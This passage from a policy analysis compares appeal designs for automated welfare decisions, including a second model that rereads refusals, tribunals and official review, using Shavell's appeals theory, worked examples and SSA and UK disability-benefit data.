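| Wrong or missing facts | Can flag a gap that the file reveals | Yes, especially after calling the claimant | Yes | Rarely |
| A misread file | Often, unless it makes the same mistake | Yes, if the official opens the original documents | Yes | Only a plain misstatement |
| A rule that differs from the law | Only if it checks the statute | Only if the official checks the statute | Yes, for this claimant | Yes |
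| A lawful rule that does not fit | Can refer the case | Only if the law allows discretion | Only if the law allows discretion | Only if nobody considered a discretion that exists |
| Typical time | Minutes | Six weeks in Britain, seven months in the US | About nine months in both countries | Can take years |
| Cost per case | Probably under 50 cents, plus officials' time | About $900 in the US | About $3,600 in the US | Usually the highest |
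| Effect on other cases | Can reread every refusal | Usually none | Usually none | Its reading of the law governs later cases |

The two American costs are the Social Security Administration's estimates, from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Reconsideration Level of Appeal* (2020). The British time for internal review is the median for new claims in April 2026, from the department's PIP statistics. The American time is the average for fiscal year 2023, reported by the Empire Justice Center, a legal advocacy group in New York, which says it had nearly doubled in four years.

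### Letting claimants find the errors

A tribunal costs far more per case than a second model, so it makes sense only if it can concentrate on decisions that are likely to be wrong. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains that people who lose often know something about whether the decision was mistaken. If those with wrong decisions are more likely to appeal, the tribunal hears a small group of cases with many errors. Correcting errors this way can be cheaper than spending more on every first decision.

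The condition for this to work perfectly, which Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment*, sets out, is:

expected gain from appealing a wrong decision > cost of appealing > expected gain from appealing a correct one

Suppose a benefit is worth $6,000, and a tribunal reverses 70% of the wrong refusals it hears and 10% of the correct ones. The expected gain from appealing is $4,200 for someone wrongly refused and $600 for someone correctly refused. If an appeal costs each person $1,000 in time, travel and worry, only the wrongly refused will appeal. If it costs $300, everyone will appeal, and Shavell's remedy is a fee. Charging $500 would raise the total cost to $800, so that only the wrongly refused would appeal. If an appeal costs $5,000, nobody will appeal, and the remedy is a subsidy.

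Disability claimants probably need help to appeal, given how few refusals people challenge. This help could be a free adviser or a clearer decision letter. A fee would deter those with the least money, whether or not their appeals were justified.

The model's main weakness here is its assumption about what claimants know. Ms A knows that she can walk less than 50 metres, so she can recognise a misread letter if the agency tells her what it read. She is unlikely to know that the statutory test is whether her disability will last twelve months, rather than whether it already has. Illness also makes appealing harder for some claimants, who may be the ones with the strongest claims. In a model by Cameron and Kornhauser, the best rule for deciding cases when litigants may be uninformed differs from the best rule when both sides are fully informed after the trial.

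Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that decision-makers take more care when they expect a mistake to be reversed. Software doesn't respond to this incentive, though the managers responsible for it might. The threat of reversal was too weak in the Robodebt scheme, where the agency could lose hundreds of cases and still continue the scheme. The threat can also distort decisions. In a formal model by Hübert (2019), an unbiased judge who strongly dislikes being reversed ends up favouring whichever side has more resources. An official with the same dislike might take more care over claimants who have lawyers.

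Shavell's original argument depends on review being expensive, but an agency that can reread a file for less than a dollar no longer has to wait for claimants to find its mistakes.

### Three designs for 10,000 refusals

The following example uses invented figures to compare three designs. An agency refuses 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 10% appeal, and the tribunal corrects 70% of the wrong refusals that reach it.

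In the first design, claimants appeal straight to the tribunal. It receives 200 wrong refusals and corrects 140.

The second design requires claimants to have a second-model review before they can go to the tribunal. If the model catches 40% of the mistakes, it corrects 80 of the 200. Half of the other 120 people give up after a second refusal, and the tribunal corrects 42 of the 60 who go on. The total is 122, so 18 fewer people get their benefit than without the extra stage. If the model catches 60%, the total is 148.

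In the third design, the second model automatically reviews every refusal before the letter goes out. It may grant a claim or refer it to an official, but it cannot confirm a refusal. If it catches 60% of the mistakes and grants those claims, it corrects 1,200. Of the 800 people still wrongly refused, 80 appeal and 56 win.

| Design | Wrong refusals corrected | People still wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
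| Tribunal alone | 140 | 1,860 |
| Compulsory second model, 40% catch rate | 122 | 1,878 |
| Compulsory second model, 60% catch rate | 148 | 1,852 |
| Second model rereads every refusal, 60% catch rate | 1,256 | 744 |

The number of cases reviewed matters more here than the reviewer's accuracy. A compulsory stage that caught every mistake would correct only 200 refusals, because only 200 of the wrongly refused people appeal. A model that checked every file but caught just 10% of the mistakes would also correct 200, and later appeals would correct another 126.

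### When a compulsory stage helps

Let m be the second model's catch rate, t the tribunal's, and s the share of wrongly rejected people who go on to the tribunal. With the compulsory stage, the share of wrong refusals corrected among people who appeal is m + (1 − m)st. Without it, the share is t. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the break-even catch rate:

break-even catch rate = t(1 − s) ÷ (1 − st)

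With t at 70% and s at 50%, this is 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 54%. If the second model catches a smaller share of wrongful refusals than that, more people remain wrongly refused than with the tribunal alone.

| Share who go on after a second refusal | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 70% | 41% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The formula assumes that the tribunal is as good at finding the mistakes the model missed as it is at finding others. If those mistakes are harder to find and the tribunal finds only 60% of them, the break-even rate at s = 50% rises from 54% to 57%. An agency can estimate m from its own tests with the shared-error formula, but has to measure s by following what people do after the second refusal.

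British disability claims give a rough idea of real values, although officials rather than a model carry out the compulsory stage. For initial decisions on Personal Independence Payment made between 2021 and 2025, 16 of every 100 completed reconsiderations changed the award, and 34 led to an appeal. The department conceded about six of these. If the rest all reached a hearing, tribunals changed about 18 more decisions. Reconsideration therefore accounted for 16 of the roughly 40 decisions that changed at some point, a catch rate of 40%.

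At most 34 of the 84 people whose award did not change went on to appeal, or 40%. If 40% go on, the break-even rate is 58%, so the stage appears to leave more people with a wrong decision than direct appeal would. But people with wrong decisions may persist more often than others, as Shavell assumes. If 70% of them go on, the break-even rate is 41%, almost exactly what the stage achieves. The formula also leaves out the stage's benefit to people who ask for reconsideration but would never have gone straight to a tribunal.

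### Who pays for the extra stage

In the United States, the case for compulsory reconsideration depends heavily on people giving up. The SSA Office of the Inspector General studied claims from 2015, when examiners granted about 12% of the claims they reconsidered. Of the people refused again, 26% did not appeal to a judge, although nearly half of those filed a new claim. A reconsideration costs $900 and a hearing $3,600, so the stage pays for itself if at least one in four reconsiderations prevents a hearing. Granting 12% of claims would save only about $435 in hearing costs per reconsideration. Including the people who did not appeal raises the saving to about $1,260.

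The Social Security Administration estimated that restoring reconsideration in the ten states without it would save $3.9 billion over ten years in programme costs, not staff time. The saving presumably comes mostly from people who never receive a benefit. Some of them would have been ineligible, but the agency had no data on the results of its 19-year trial without the stage. The Social Security Advisory Board also found that missing data hampered its attempt to evaluate reconsideration.

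British reconsideration had a better financial case in 2019–20. *The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right first time* (Latimer, Shah and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a reconsideration cost the department £66 to £92 and an appeal £285 to £399. Officials changed the award in 29% of reconsiderations. If each change prevented an appeal, the stage saved slightly more than it cost, even without counting the appeals avoided because people gave up.

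A second model is cheap enough to pay for itself even if it deters no one from appealing. Making its review a compulsory stage could still do harm if claimants received a second refusal letter, but the agency can avoid sending one by having the model review the file while the case waits for a hearing. If the model flags the refusal as a mistake and an official agrees, the official grants the claim. Every other case stays in the queue without the claimant doing anything more. Claimants appeal only once, so s is close to 100% and any catch rate above zero helps. With the invented inputs, a model that catches 40% of the mistakes raises the number corrected from 140 to 164, provided the official agrees. Medicare Advantage already does something similar by forwarding upheld refusals to an independent reviewer.

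An agency could instead make the extra stage optional. Shavell (2009), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, proposes letting people who lose in court choose between a full appeal and a cheap preliminary screening. Those with strong cases would go straight to the full appeal, and those who were unsure would use the screening and save the expense of a full appeal if their prospects were poor. He starts from the fact that about three quarters of American court appeals fail. Most disability hearings succeed, however, so more claimants should go directly to the tribunal. In Shavell's model, a negative screening also ends the case, which would be too harsh when the screener is a model that misses many mistakes.

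The law can also limit compulsory stages. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a 2021 report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes a 2020 High Court case about a sickness benefit that claimants could receive during an appeal but not during the compulsory reconsideration before it. The court held that, for these claimants, requiring reconsideration first was an unjustified obstacle to reaching a tribunal.

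### Weighing wrong refusals against wrong grants

Rereading every refusal corrects the most mistakes, but it also creates new ones. If the second model wrongly grants 5% of the 8,000 claims the agency rightly refused, it makes 400 errors. Compared with the tribunal alone, the third design then helps 1,116 more people who are entitled to the benefit and pays 400 who are not. It is therefore better unless a wrong grant is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

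This result depends on how many of the refusals were wrong. If only 500 of the 10,000 were, the same model would correctly grant 300 claims and wrongly grant 475. An agency that wrongly refuses few claims therefore has less reason to let a second model grant claims alone. Agencies should audit their refusals before deciding whether to allow this.

A wrong refusal can cost the claimant much more than the benefit. Latimer and colleagues describe a 65-year-old man whose disability payment stopped after a reassessment. Losing it subjected him to a cap on his total benefits, which cut his housing benefit to 50p a week. He fell more than £4,000 behind on his rent before the council paid, and his wife lost her carer's allowance. He eventually won his appeal. A wrong grant mainly costs public money, unless the agency later demands repayment from someone who has already spent the money.

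Wrong grants are harder to discover, because the people who receive them have no reason to appeal. American law therefore requires officials to check at least half of all new disability grants before payment begins. According to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, they checked 354,496 grants in fiscal year 2024 and expected to change 1.6% of them to refusals. The agency estimated that these reviews saved about $12 for each dollar spent. But it expected about 45% of the changed decisions to be reversed on appeal, so the reviews create some wrong refusals too.

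The law requires no such check of refusals. The agency's staff manual, Social Security Administration (2025), describes optional "targeted denial reviews", in which a predictive model selects refusals for officials to examine. These reviews are the closest existing equivalent to the third design. An agency that wanted to treat the two kinds of error equally would routinely check both grants and refusals.

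### What it costs to refer cases to officials

The agency can prevent most wrong grants by having an official review every claim the model would grant. In the example, officials would receive 1,600 files, of which 1,200 contain a real mistake. The American checks of disability decisions cost about $168 each, so at that rate these reviews would cost about $269,000. At two hours per file, they would take two officials a year.

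Officials will also make mistakes. If they accept 90% of the model's correct suggestions and reject 80% of its wrong ones, they correct 1,080 refusals and grant 80 people a benefit by mistake. Later appeals correct about 64 more refusals. Compared with automatic grants, 112 fewer people get a benefit they are entitled to, and 320 fewer get one by mistake. Leaving aside the officials' time, referring cases to them is better if a wrong grant is at least about a third as bad as a wrong refusal.

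The officials' time costs $840 for each wrong grant they prevent. That is more than a one-off payment of $300, but very little compared with a long-term disability benefit. The Social Security Administration's figures imply that each grant its checks permanently reversed would have cost the federal government about $290,000 over the person's lifetime. A person wrongly refused for good could lose a similar amount, so the agency also should not save money by letting refusals stand without an official reading them.

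### A small benefit with fixed rules

If a $300 winter heating payment depends on age, address and income, most mistakes will come from wrong records or badly coded rules. The second model should review every refusal, and it can grant a claim without an official if an ordinary program confirms each condition from reliable records. When the records conflict, an official should call the claimant. Anyone still refused should be able to go directly to a tribunal, which can decide most of these cases from the documents alone.

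The main danger in this design is a wrong rule that nobody challenges. An appeal with a 70% chance of winning $300 is worth $210 on average, so someone who would lose $250 in time and wages has no financial reason to bring one. The same error might affect thousands of people. Shavell makes the general point that a ruling can be worth far more to society than to the person who appeals. The agency should therefore audit a sample of refusals against the statute, and the government should pay for advice organisations to bring test cases. When a test case succeeds, the agency needs to reopen similar cases, since few of the other claimants will appeal.

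### A disability assessment

For a claim like Ms A's, the first step should be to find missing evidence. In the inspector general's sample of 100 successful reconsiderations, new medical evidence was the main reason in 63. The examiner took a different view of the original evidence in only 13. A second model that reread the original files could have helped with those 13, but probably with few of the 63.

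The agency should therefore ask Ms A about missing documents before it refuses her claim. The second model then checks the complete file and refers possible mistakes to an official, who can speak to her and override the software. If the agency still refuses her claim, she should need only one appeal to reach the tribunal. While she waits, the agency can look at the claim again and concede if she is right.

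This arrangement could lengthen the queue for hearings, because people no longer drop out after a second refusal. The Social Security Administration estimated that without reconsideration in the ten states, the average wait for a hearing would be about two months longer for everyone by late 2021. That delay would do substantial harm to people with good claims, though the earlier rereading should offset part of it. In the example with referral to officials, the number of wrongly refused people falls from 2,000 to 920, so the number of them who appeal falls from 200 to 92. If the queue still grows, the agency should hire more officials to settle strong appeals before it considers making claimants appeal twice.

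### Recovering an alleged debt

When an agency claims that someone owes it money, the agency should have to prove the debt, and the review should begin before it sends a demand. A second model can check every proposed demand, but it should only be able to cancel a demand or refer it to an official. The official should then confirm the remaining demands from original evidence, such as payslips for the weeks in question. The debts refunded after Robodebt averaged about A$1,500, so a check costing close to the American price of $168 would have been affordable.

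A second model alone would have given Mr C little protection. If it had only his annual income and an instruction to average it, the model would have calculated the same false debt. People who dispute a debt therefore need direct access to a tribunal, without a compulsory internal review first. If the tribunal rejects the method of calculation, its ruling should stop the agency from using that method on others unless the agency appeals.

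The agency should also suspend collection until the appeal ends. This would give people who do owe the money a reason to appeal just to delay paying, which breaks the separation between valid and invalid appeals that Shavell's model relies on. The agency could charge modest interest on debts that the tribunal upholds, and waive it for people in hardship. Some people would still appeal only to gain time, but the agency can collect a valid debt nine months later, whereas a family that has lost its rent money to a false debt may not be able to wait that long for a refund.
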